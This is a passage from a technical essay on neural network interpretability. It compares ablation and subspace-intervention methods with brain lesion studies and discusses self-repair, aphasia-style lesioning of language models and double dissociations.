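- The network solves the task.

The proof works because each input produces a distinct hidden state. An unlimited map can identify the input from that state, calculate the value of the algorithm's variable and store it in one coordinate. When a researcher changes that coordinate, the map converts the result back into a hidden state that gives the output the algorithm predicts. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce the outputs.

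The experiments go beyond the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. With a flexible map, the algorithm for comparing pairs reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. In another task, a language model reads that Kristi gave something away and has to name the recipient, who appeared earlier in the text. The alignment was essentially perfect for untrained models of every size. Scores like these measure how capable the map is.

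However, an algorithm that stored the exact identity of one of the four objects stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the most flexible map tested was not flexible enough. The claim that any algorithm fits any network is therefore true of maps in general, but not of every map a researcher can train.

One reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, to which the theorem does not apply. In the language model experiments, scores with linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps one allows. They also write that nobody has found a variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. That claim depends partly on definitions, since they count features that need several dimensions as linear, while Sutter and colleagues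 cite the circular arrangement of weekdays as evidence of non-linear storage. Linear maps can still produce misleading results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that one joined two unrelated directions into an apparent variable.

The other reply is to require that the map work on new inputs. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited set of examples. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this and call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting. A map they tested had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training data. But the maps for untrained networks did work on new sentences made from familiar names, so an ordinary held-out set is too easy a test.

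Even a map that passes a harder test may not identify one algorithm or one location. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for the finding that several algorithms can match the same network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable.

Tests of single latents have few of these problems because they leave little room for fitting. In a layer of 512 units, a researcher looking for one unit has 512 choices, while one looking for a direction can adjust 511 angles, and one fitting a flexible map can adjust far more parameters. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the score comes from the search.

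## What an ablation shows

Ablating a single unit requires almost no fitting, but the result is hard to interpret. A researcher can wrongly conclude that the network needs the unit for any function it loses, or that it doesn't use the unit for any function it keeps. Neurologists draw the same two conclusions from damaged brains, and can be wrong for either one.

### Three confounds in brain lesions

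*Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) reviews animal experiments in which lesions misled researchers. Some of the mistakes came from fibres of passage, nerve fibres that run through or under a region on their way between other regions. A surgeon who removes the region by suction usually cuts them too. Monkeys that had lost the orbitofrontal cortex in this way were slow to relearn which of two choices earned a reward after the experimenter switched them, so researchers credited the region with this kind of relearning. Later experimenters killed the region's cells with a toxin that spares passing fibres, and the monkeys relearned normally. The difficulty returned when the experimenters used suction on a small part of the region, chosen to cut the fibres. With both suction and toxin, the monkeys failed to lower their valuation of a food after eating their fill of it, so that deficit is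 much better evidence of what the region does.

A lesion can also disturb distant regions that relied on the damaged one for input, so a function that disappears may have depended on one of those regions.

The third confound is recovery, which can hide a region's contribution. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger eye movements. Permanently removing either one disturbs these movements only temporarily, while removing both disturbs them permanently, which suggests two independent routes. However, when researchers temporarily numbed the colliculus and stimulated the frontal eye field, this evoked an eye movement only about half the time, and the eyes landed in unusually variable places. Apparently, the frontal eye field can trigger eye movements reliably without the colliculus only after the brain has had time to reorganise.

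### Silencing a region and removing it

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) compared suddenly silencing brain areas with permanently removing them. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill* (Kawai, Markman and colleagues, 2015), had found that rats could still perform the learned movements after losing their motor cortex. Otchy and colleagues injected five trained rats with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, in a far smaller part of the motor cortex than the earlier lesions had destroyed. The rats' performance dropped sharply and their paw movements became disordered. The researchers later removed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days after the operation it performed as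 well as before.

They then repeated the comparison in zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. A small brain area called Nif sends input to HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing. Five birds with permanent lesions of Nif began singing again after two days, and their songs were close to normal. Another five, with Nif silenced by muscimol, sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs were as unstructured as those of birds that have lost HVC. The drug had probably not leaked into HVC, because the same dose injected closer to HVC had no effect on the song.

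To see what happened in the days between, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. They attempted this in 11 birds and destroyed more than 80% of Nif in four. HVC's activity between songs fell at once, then regained about 63% of the loss in 3.4 hours on average. Some of the first songs after the lesion were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during song was back to normal by the third. Relearning is unlikely to explain the recovery, because the birds in the earlier group had not sung at all before their songs were found to be normal, and the timing of HVC's activity recovered mostly at night. Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC's neurons lost input that helped them fire, then adjusted their sensitivity until they could fire without it. A computer model of HVC behaved this way.

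Silencing Nif ruined the song although Nif does not store it. But the size of the effect seems to depend on how researchers disturb the area. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, 200-millisecond pulses of light aimed at Nif's connections to HVC did not change the songs of four birds. In Reardon's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (2015), the neuroscientist Karl Deisseroth is not surprised that temporary and permanent manipulations have different effects. He points out that the brain operates on several timescales, so any manipulation may show only part of what the brain is doing.

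### The same confounds in a network

A trained network's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further, so an ablated network doesn't recover over days as the birds did. It is more like a bird in the first hour after an injection, and any disturbance the ablation causes in later layers persists.

Fibres of passage have a close counterpart in networks where each layer adds its result to a running total from earlier layers. Suppose a layer receives a total of 5, adds 2 and passes on 7. Setting the total to zero after the layer removes all 7, although the layer added only 2. To ablate the layer alone, a researcher has to remove the 2 and keep the 5. There may be no similar way to separate what a single unit carries. In the rotated disc model, w₁ carries part of the size and part of the colour, so fixing it disturbs both.

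Distant effects can arise just as they did in HVC. Suppose a later unit switches on when its two inputs add up to more than 6. One input is 4 if there should be a tree and 1 if there should not, and the other is always 3. The total is 7 with a tree and 4 without, so the unit switches on only for trees. If a researcher sets the constant input to zero, the totals become 4 and 1, the unit never switches on, and the trees disappear. But the ablated input carried no information about trees and only kept the later unit close to its threshold. If the researcher had fixed it at its usual 3, nothing would have changed.

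### What to put in the unit's place

An ablation always measures the effect of replacing a unit's value with a particular value. Suppose the output is y = 2h, where h is uniformly distributed between 2 and 4. Setting h to zero lowers y by 6 on average. Fixing h at its mean, 3, makes y always 6, which preserves the average of y but removes its variation between 4 and 8. Zero is the right replacement for measuring how much h adds to y, and the mean is the right one for testing whether differences in h matter.

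Another option is resampling, which replaces h with its value from a different, randomly chosen run. A fourth is to search for the best constant, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes. Write L(a) for the network's average loss when the constant a replaces the unit's value. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* for which L is smallest. The other methods also replace the unit with something unrelated to the current input, either a fixed value or a random one, A. If A is random, the expected loss is an average of L(a) over its possible values, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member:

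L(a*) ≤ E[L(A)]

Optimal ablation thus never gives a larger loss than zero, mean or resampled ablation. There is no general formula for a*, but *Optimal ablation for interpretability* reports that gradient descent finds good values in practice.

The table gives the average squared change in y for two small networks. In the second network, h is −1 or 1 with equal probability and y = h², so y is always 1.

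| Replacement for h | y = 2h | y = h² |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 37.33 | 1 |
| Mean | 1.33 | 1 |
| Value from another run | 2.67 | 0 |
| Best constant | 1.33 | 0 |

In the second network, the mean of h is 0, a value that h never takes. The variation in h makes no difference to y, so mean ablation changes every output only because it sets h to this unnatural value.

Replacing a unit with the constant that gives the smallest loss is not always the most informative ablation. If a unit adds the same amount of blue to the sky in every picture, replacing it with the best constant changes nothing, whereas setting it to zero removes that blue from every sky. The unit contributes to the sky's colour but encodes nothing about the sky, because its value never varies. The best constant may also be a value the unit never takes, because it is chosen only to minimize the loss.

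Zero can be a more natural value than the mean. A feature that is 0 in 95% of places and 10 in the rest has a mean of 0.5, a value it never takes. Most sparse autoencoder features behave roughly like this. If the tree units are also usually inactive, fixing them at their mean might put a faint trace of tree everywhere, and Bau and colleagues' choice of zero would be better. Checking this requires the distribution of those units' values.

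### When the function survives

Suppose y = max(a, b), the larger of two units' values, with a = b = 1. Setting either unit to zero leaves y at 1, but setting both to zero lowers y to 0. Someone who tested the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. If b were 0.9, ablating a would lower y by only 0.1, even though a alone had determined y. The size of the effect depends on how close b is to a, so it is weak evidence of a's role before the ablation.

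Shapley values are one remedy. Beguš and colleagues used them to divide credit between a code bit and the noise. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the units can be added. Here, whichever unit is added first raises y from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit.

That is fairer than giving both units zero, but it hides how they work together. The table compares the maximum with two other ways of combining the units.

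| Units left in place | Larger of a and b | Average of a and b | Smaller of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only a | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only b | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first network either unit is enough to produce y, in the second each contributes half, and in the third both are required. The Shapley values are the same in all three, so a researcher should also report the result for each combination of units. This is easy for two units but not for many, since 20 units have 1,048,576 combinations. In practice, researchers estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orderings of the units.

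This kind of redundancy could explain why the kitchen generator drew large windows while its window unit was inactive. More generally, Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) warn in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* that such experiments are hard to interpret when functions are distributed over large networks.

### Compensation within a single run

In the example of the maximum, b has the same value whether or not a is present. In language models, later components can also change their values in response to an ablation and partly compensate for it, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more than usual. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training, so the effect could not have come from practice with missing units.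 Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), found self-repair in several model families when they ablated single attention heads. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overcompensating.

Ordinary arithmetic can produce self-repair, although the word "repair" suggests a purpose. Many networks divide a layer's values by a measure of their overall size. Suppose a layer has two values, 3 and 4, which both raise the score of the same word. The network divides each by their joint length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the word's score is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Ablating the 3 would lower the score by 0.6 if the divisor stayed at 5. But the length is now 4, so the remaining value becomes 4/4 = 1 and the score falls by only 0.4. The change in divisor offsets a third of the expected drop. Rushing and Nanda identified this kind of rescaling as one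 cause of self-repair, along with small groups of neurons that respond to the ablation.

A researcher can measure the repair by running the ablation twice, once normally and once with every later component held at its value from the untouched run. In the example, holding the divisor at 5 gives a loss of 0.6, the direct effect, while letting it change gives 0.4, the total effect. The difference of 0.2 is the repair. Nobody can make this measurement in a living brain, because it would require holding every other neuron at its earlier activity. The direct effect also has a weakness, since it combines an ablated component with later components whose values were computed while it was intact.

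### Language models that take aphasia tests

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. In 2026, three groups damaged language models and scored them with tests that clinicians give to patients, or adaptations of those tests. These models produce text rather than pictures or sounds, but the experiments show on a large scale how much an ablation's result depends on its controls.

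In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model most closely linked to each type of aphasia. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared a damaged model's errors with those of stroke patients whose brain scans they had. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged each part of several models in turn and recorded the symptoms.

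| | Wang and colleagues | Fridriksson and colleagues | Roll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | OLMo and OLMoE | Vicuna, 13 billion parameters | Five models of about 1 billion parameters |
| Target | Units ranked by their link to Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia | Weights in one of 40 layers | One of seven weight matrices in one layer |
| Damage | Zeroing units or giving them random weights | Multiplying weights by random noise | Setting weights to zero |
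| Severity | 0.5 to 2% of units | 10 to 90% of weights, at many noise levels | 25 to 100% of the matrix |
| Main control | Equal numbers of random units | Randomly chosen patients | Random weights, other baselines and lesions of similar strength |

Wang and colleagues ranked the units by training copies of each model on the speech of people with one type of aphasia and recording which units contributed most to the training. OLMoE has 64 groups of weights, called experts, in each of its 16 layers, so 2% of its units is about 20 experts. Damaging the top-ranked units lowered scores on a text version of a clinical test more than damaging random units did. When asked "How are you today?", OLMo with its Wernicke-linked units damaged replied, "You are not an AI model."

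Damaging random units is a weak control, because a unit that contributes heavily to training on aphasic speech may contribute heavily to training on any speech. The method may therefore find generally important units rather than aphasia-related ones. Ranking the units by their contribution to training on healthy speech and damaging the highest-ranked ones would check this. The aphasia test's diagnostic cut-off is not much help either, because it is 93.8 out of 100 and the undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82. A loss of about one point would be enough for a diagnosis.

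The overall scores don't distinguish the two types of aphasia well either. In OLMo, damage to Broca-linked and Wernicke-linked units eventually lowered the score by similar amounts. In OLMoE, Wernicke-linked damage lowered it faster, which Wang and colleagues attribute to OLMoE's more modular design. But a faster fall in the overall score is a difference in severity. To establish two different disorders, the researchers would need to show that the two kinds of damage affect different parts of the test.

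### Whether the symptoms resemble those of patients

Fridriksson and colleagues report a close match between the damaged model and human patients. They fitted regressions that predict damage in 24 brain regions from a patient's errors, then applied them to the damaged model's errors. For each way of damaging the model, they compared the predicted brain lesion with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The predicted lesion matched these patients better than random patients in 67.1% of 1,987 conditions for naming pictures and 68.3% of 2,228 for completing sentences. The average gains in correlation were modest, at 0.013 for pictures and 0.071 for sentences.

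This test reveals little about how the model is organised. The regressions had already been fitted to the lesions and errors of these same patients. Patients with similar errors should therefore tend to have the predicted lesions, even if a researcher had invented the errors used to make the predictions. Running the test on invented errors would show how much of the result comes from the model. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they say that the anatomical pattern they found may come from the human data. Two of them also have ownership interests in companies with patents related to the method.

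Roll and colleagues scored damaged models and patients for the same symptoms and found that the differences were larger than the similarities. Trouble finding words appeared in 22.2% of the patients' and control speakers' texts but in only 0.3% of the models'. Repetition was more common in the models' texts (43.4% versus 10.9%).

Most of the symptoms in the damaged models were not due to the damage. In answers to open-ended prompts, symptoms involving meaning averaged 4.3% in damaged models and 4.4% in intact ones. The category that includes repetition, stock phrases and wandering off topic averaged 33.4% in damaged models and 32.3% in intact ones. These averages include lesions that did little, so individual lesions may have had large effects. But a high rate of repetition after an ablation is evidence of damage only if the intact model repeats itself less. The researchers always chose the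 model's most probable next word, which encourages repetition.

### What the symptoms reveal about the components

Comparing one lesion with another avoids some of these problems. Of the seven matrices that Roll and colleagues tested in each layer, four belong to attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and three to the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Feed-forward damage produced relatively more vague and formulaic answers, while attention damage impaired fluency and word forms more. This difference remained when the researchers subtracted the intact models' symptoms and when they compared lesions that produced equally many symptoms. But it is a difference between averages. A classifier that used the symptoms of a single lesion to tell attention from feed-forward damage was right only 55.3% of the time on a model it had not seen, compared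 with 50% for guessing.

They also checked whether using zero mattered by replacing the weights with the mean of the matrix instead. The results were similar, but this was nearly the same intervention because the weights average close to zero. Together, the replacements were only 0.2% as large as the weights they replaced. Replacing the matrix's output with its average output would have been a stronger check, because that average can be far from zero.

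In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, ablating a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, but damaging several layers at once brought symptoms back. Removing a quarter of one feed-forward matrix in those layers led to repetition in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for one of the attention matrices. Either redundancy or self-repair could explain why single layers seemed not to matter, and measuring direct effects would help distinguish them.

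Omitted function words and shortened sentences were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and damage in the last 30% of the network had almost no effect. Every later layer depends on the output of the first layers, so damage there may simply spread furthest. The pattern is therefore not enough to show that the first layers encode grammar. Roll and colleagues call their symptom profiles a "controlled stress test" and do not claim that the profiles show a component's normal function.

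### What would settle an ablation claim

Suppose that setting 20 units to zero removes the trees from a generator's pictures. The units may specify where trees go, or they may only supply steady input that later layers need to draw trees. A researcher can distinguish these possibilities by resampling, which means giving the units their values from another run, and checking where trees appear as well as how many disappear. The trees should move towards their positions in the other run's picture if the units specify where trees go, and stay where they were if the units only supply steady input.

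A researcher could also imitate the birds' recovery by leaving the units at zero and retraining only the thresholds of later units. If the trees come back in their old places, the information about them must have survived elsewhere. Retraining every weight would be less informative, because the network could then learn to draw trees in a new way. For the same reason, the Nif experiments needed songs that recovered without practice.

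If the trees survive the ablation, the researcher should measure the units' direct effect on trees with the later layers held fixed, and then ablate the 20 units together with others that might replace them. A direct effect would mean that the units normally contribute to the trees and that later layers compensate for their loss. If there is no direct effect but the trees vanish when a second set of units is also ablated, the first set could at least substitute for the second. Both tests must show no effect, at several baselines and in pictures that ordinarily contain trees, before there is a good case that the generator does not use those 20 units to draw trees.

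## What a double dissociation shows

Suppose that ablating a set of units removes the trees from a generator's pictures and leaves the doors. Trees may just be easier to lose than doors, so this result does not show that the two depend on different parts of the network. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) compare this to a person with a damaged knee who walks normally but cannot run. Both activities need the knee, but running demands more of it and so fails first.

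Neuropsychologists therefore look for another patient with the opposite problem. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes two well-known patients with reading disorders. KT could read all regular words and invented words but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint". WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. KT's problem alone might mean only that irregular words are harder, but then WB should not have read real words so much better than invented ones. Many psychologists concluded that people read by two routes, one that looks up whole words and one that applies spelling rules.

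### One resource, two functions

The knee example can be written as a small model. Let two functions, A and B, depend on one resource r, which is 1 in an intact system:

A = r

B = min(1, 2r)

Halving r lowers A to 0.5 and leaves B at 1, because B needs only half of the resource. This is a single dissociation, although the system has no separate parts. No value of r impairs B without also impairing A.

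The same holds for any two functions A = f(r) and B = g(r) that never fall as a single resource r rises. Suppose two damaged systems have resources r₁ and r₂, and the first does worse on A, so that f(r₁) < f(r₂). Then r₁ < r₂, because otherwise f(r₁) would be at least f(r₂). Since g never falls either, g(r₁) ≤ g(r₂). The system that does worse on A therefore cannot do better on B, which rules out a crossed pattern.

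The proof compares two systems on the same function, so it does not apply if we only ask which function each system does better. For example, let A = r as before and B = 2r − 0.5, kept between 0 and 1. A patient with r = 0.75 scores 0.75 on A and 1 on B, while a patient with r = 0.25 scores 0.25 on A and 0 on B. The first patient does better on B than on A, and the second does better on A than on B, but the first, who has more of the resource, scores higher than the second on both. Bullinaria calls such a pattern a resource artefact and warns against inferring separate modules from it.

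A true crossed pattern rules out a single resource that helps both functions, but it rules out little else. A single quantity can still produce the pattern if raising it helps one function and harms the other. Suppose a person judges a face to be known whenever its familiarity exceeds a threshold. Damage that raises the threshold leaves the person able to reject strangers but unable to recognise friends, while damage that lowers it leaves them able to recognise friends but prone to mistaking strangers for people they know.

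Two resources can produce a crossed pattern even if both functions use both of them. Let

A = (2r + s)/3

B = (r + 2s)/3

with r = s = 1 in the intact system. Halving r gives A = 0.67 and B = 0.83, and halving s gives the reverse. If a clinician counts any score above 0.8 as normal, each patient seems to have lost one function and kept the other intact.

A spatial map can also produce a double dissociation. Damage to different places in the visual cortex causes blindness in different parts of the visual field, but as Bullinaria notes, the cortex is not naturally divided into modules for those parts. The hidden units in an image generator are also spatial maps, so zeroing their left or right half might remove trees from the same side of the picture, but this would not show that the two sides have separate mechanisms.

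Even when each function has its own component, a double dissociation does not show what that component does. Bullinaria and Chater (1993) point out in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* that short-term and long-term memory could share many modules and differ in only two, one specific to each. A double dissociation is also not always the most useful evidence. Chater argues that a single dissociation can be a powerful constraint if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. For example, WB's trouble with invented words challenges some neural network models of reading even without the contrasting case of KT.

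### The dispute over networks

Researchers can test the inference on artificial networks because they know how the networks are built. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged a network that pronounces words by way of their meanings. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with hidden layers of ten units between them. Groups of ten "clean-up" units exchanged activity with the meaning and sound units until the network settled into a stable pattern. This helped it turn a roughly correct meaning into the exact one. The network learned 40 words, and the concrete words had more active meaning features than the abstract ones.

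Removing connections from the letters to the hidden layer mainly impaired the network's reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired its reading of concrete words. Two patients show the same contrast. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, and the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words. According to Plaut, the network produced this double dissociation without having separable components.

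Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is about the word "module". Concrete words, with their richer meanings, rely more on the clean-up units, while abstract words rely more on the direct connections. Damage at the two sites should therefore have opposite effects whether or not we call them modules, much as in the example of two shared resources.

That reply does not cover another of Plaut's findings, which Malharin and colleagues report, that random damage to either site sometimes produced the deficit more typical of damage to the other. Malharin and colleagues tested whether this would also happen in a simpler network, with 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to one another. They trained ten such networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at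 one site. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies were more impaired on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units impaired concrete words more in nearly every case.

Malharin and colleagues conclude that damage to a single set of connections can produce a double dissociation. But they counted a copy as having a selective deficit if its average error was larger for one type of word than for the other. One resource can reproduce this kind of difference between functions, so the researchers would also need to show that each of two copies does better than the other on one type of word. The averages could also depend on a few words, especially since there were only 20 abstract ones. Splitting each type of word into halves would help, because a copy with a real deficit for concrete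 words should do worse on both halves.

Bullinaria and Chater had earlier found crossed patterns in a much smaller network, with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. For 224 of the 256 possible strings of eight binary digits, the network had to copy the string (the rule). For the other 32, which began with 0000 or 1111, it had to flip the last three digits (the sub-rule). The table gives the percentage of strings of each kind that the damaged network got wrong.

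| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the sub-rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking all weights equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one input connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing another input connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The two hidden units form a crossed pair, and so do the two connections. Bullinaria and Chater nevertheless distrust these results. The network had twice as many hidden units as it needed, but a few units and connections still had so much influence that removing one caused a dissociation. Those units performed no identifiable function on their own. The statistical test was also unreliable. In 10,000 trials with random, untrained weights, 806 differences between rule and sub-rule were statistically significant, when about 100 should be by chance. This is probably because the test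 treats each string as independent, although the same weights determine the errors on all of them.

In 1995, Bullinaria and Chater concluded that only single dissociations remain once a non-modular network is large enough, with regular items surviving more damage than irregular ones. Bullinaria later proposed checking whether a network is large enough by comparing each unit's contribution to an output with the total. If contributions of 10 and −6 add up to 4, removing the unit that contributes 10 leaves −6 and reverses the answer. If 100 units contribute 0.04 each, removing one barely changes the total. In a network with 30 hidden units, many contributions were larger than the total, but in one with 100, very few were. He suggests that a network may need tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid artefacts of small size.

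This objection is stronger when a network serves as a model of the brain than when researchers want to understand the network itself. If the brain spreads its processing over far more neurons, a pattern that depends on one influential unit is weak evidence about patients. But the unit is still influential in that network, so a researcher studying an image generator can't dismiss a crossed pattern just because the layer is small. The pattern alone is not a reason to think that the units encode trees or doors, however.

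Bullinaria also reports an exception to the 1995 conclusion. He trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones, light damage mostly impaired the regular items and heavy damage mostly impaired the irregular ones. Removing hidden units and removing connections affected the two kinds of item at different rates, so he could produce a double dissociation by choosing the right amount of each. Large distributed networks can therefore produce double dissociations too, although this one needed a careful balance of frequency, regularity and damage.

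### Looking for separate subspaces

The dispute was about when a crossed pattern appears without separate parts. A network may also have separate parts that lesions of single units do not reveal, because each part is a subspace. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for such subspaces in recurrent networks, which update their hidden values at each step of a task.

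They convert the list of hidden values h into new coordinates z = Qh, where Q is a table of weights. They then divide z into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. They compare three kinds of Q:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a set of units.
- An orthogonal map rotates the space, as distributed alignment search does, and keeps the coordinates at right angles.
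- An invertible linear map can also stretch and slant the space, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches.

A training procedure adjusts Q so that a simple readout can produce the right answer to task A from A's block and the right answer to task B from B's block. To test the division, Saha and colleagues set one block to zero at every time step, convert the result back into hidden values and let the network continue. They measure the loss of accuracy on new trials and calculate a double dissociation index,

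DDI = max( min(T₁, T₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0 )

where T₁ and T₂ are the drops in accuracy on the task that each ablation targets, and C₁ and C₂ are the drops on the other task. The index is positive only if the smaller targeted drop exceeds the larger collateral drop.

One set of ten networks received moving coloured stimuli and had to report either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. The table shows their average accuracy with a linear map.

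| Ablated | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The average targeted drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the average collateral drops are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. A perfect score would be 1, but a network that guesses is right half the time, so accuracy should not fall by much more than 37 points. The result is therefore about three quarters of the practical maximum. With permutations and rotations, the index was close to zero.

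Ablating the remainder lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points. So the motion and colour tasks each have a subspace that matters mainly to that task, but both also depend on something outside these subspaces. This is still a double dissociation, which does not require the tasks to be completely separate.

The main experiment used networks of 256 units that had learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared the task of responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus with the task of choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, which keeps each unit's value positive, and others used tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Earlier researchers had found groups of specialised units in softplus networks but not in tanh networks. Saha and colleagues counted a unit as specialised if its activity varied more than three times as much in one task as in the other.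 By this measure, 74% of units were specialised in softplus networks and 30% in tanh networks.

| Way of dividing the network | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units, ranked by how their activity varies | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal map | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better set of units raised the tanh figure only to 0.08. Ablating units in the tanh network would therefore suggest that the two tasks share everything, but rotating the space reveals parts that matter much more to one task than to the other. This is good evidence that a single latent can be the wrong thing to test. The linear figures are probably somewhat too high, because they are the best results over all the subspace sizes and stretching limits the researchers tried.

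### Why a linear map can separate more

The linear result is also harder to interpret as a lesion. Suppose two hidden values are h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1. Function A uses a = h₁, and function B uses b = h₁ + h₂ = 2. Setting h₁ to zero changes a to 0 but also lowers b to 1. No rotation avoids this, because the directions that A and B use are not at right angles. A linear map can avoid it by using a and b as its coordinates. Setting a to 0 while keeping b at 2 removes A's input and preserves B's, but converting back gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2, so the intervention has also raised h₂ from 1 to 2.

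But this "ablation" also doubles h₂, which offsets the effect on B of removing h₁. It shows that a researcher can change a without changing b, which is weaker evidence than showing that they have separate mechanisms. In a single step, a linear map can change one readout without changing another whenever the two use different directions. This is harder in a recurrent network, because the altered values affect all the later steps.

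Saha and colleagues ran two controls for the motion and colour networks. Random maps with the same amount of stretching had an average index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. The trained maps in this comparison averaged 0.261. A flexible map is therefore not enough by itself to produce a high index, but neither control tests whether the search would separate two functions that really do share their machinery.

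Other pairs of tasks test this better. The researchers paired the task of choosing the stronger stimulus with a version that puts a delay between the stimuli, and with another that adds stimuli the network must ignore. Even with the best settings, the index was at most 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. The search therefore does not separate every pair of tasks, which makes the result for the unrelated tasks much more convincing.

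### Axes that predict but hardly matter

Saha and colleagues also fitted a regression to the hidden values at the end of the stimulus to find the single direction in the motion and colour networks that best predicted each variable. The direction for motion explained 77% of the variation in motion strength, and the one for colour 76% of the variation in colour strength. A direction for the cue explained more than 99.9% of its variation. But removing any one of these directions at every time step changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

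These directions encode motion, colour and the cue, but the network can do without any one of them, probably because the same information exists in other directions. The dissociation became stronger as the researchers enlarged the blocks to about 15 dimensions each. Ablating 15 dimensions is a stronger intervention than ablating one, but size alone does not explain the contrast, since blocks of up to 50 dimensions had almost no selective effect when the researchers used permutations or rotations.

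The results for pretrained image and language models are weaker evidence because they come from retrieval tests. Saha and colleagues gave the image classifier Swin-Base 10,000 pictures of 100 scenes, each in 100 artistic styles. They found each picture's 99 nearest neighbours within the "style" subspace and within the "content" subspace. With a linear map, neighbours in the style subspace shared the picture's style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 1.1 with a permutation. Language models showed a similar pattern for grammar and meaning.

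These ratios measure what information each subspace carries. The paper's abstract describes the subspaces as dissociating under ablation, but the researchers did not test whether the model could still recognise objects with the content subspace removed. They list such tests as a next step, and the result with the single axes is a reason not to assume their outcome.

### A crossed table for a generator

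A researcher can run the same kind of test on an image generator. Suppose one set of units, T, seems to control trees and another, D, doors. The researcher generates the same pictures with each set ablated in turn and measures the area that trees and doors cover. The figures here are invented and are percentages of the usual area.

| Ablated | Trees | Doors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
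| T | 35 | 94 |
| D | 92 | 40 |
| Random units | 97 | 96 |

A double dissociation compares the two ablations within each column. Ablating T removes more of the trees than ablating D does, and fewer of the doors. This requires no common scale for trees and doors, which is useful for properties as different as the number of clicks and their frequency. Bits 0 and 1 of the whale network fail the test on the averages for doses of 1 and above, because bit 0 changes the frequency far more than bit 1 does, but the two change the number of clicks by nearly equal amounts.

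The two interventions should be equally strong. Ablating 20 units in each set does not guarantee this, since one set may have much larger values than the other. The researcher could match the total change in the layer's values, and should repeat the test at several strengths because a pattern like Bullinaria's may appear at only some of them. The same problem affects the comparison between softplus and tanh networks, because softplus values are always positive, so setting a block to zero may disturb those networks more.

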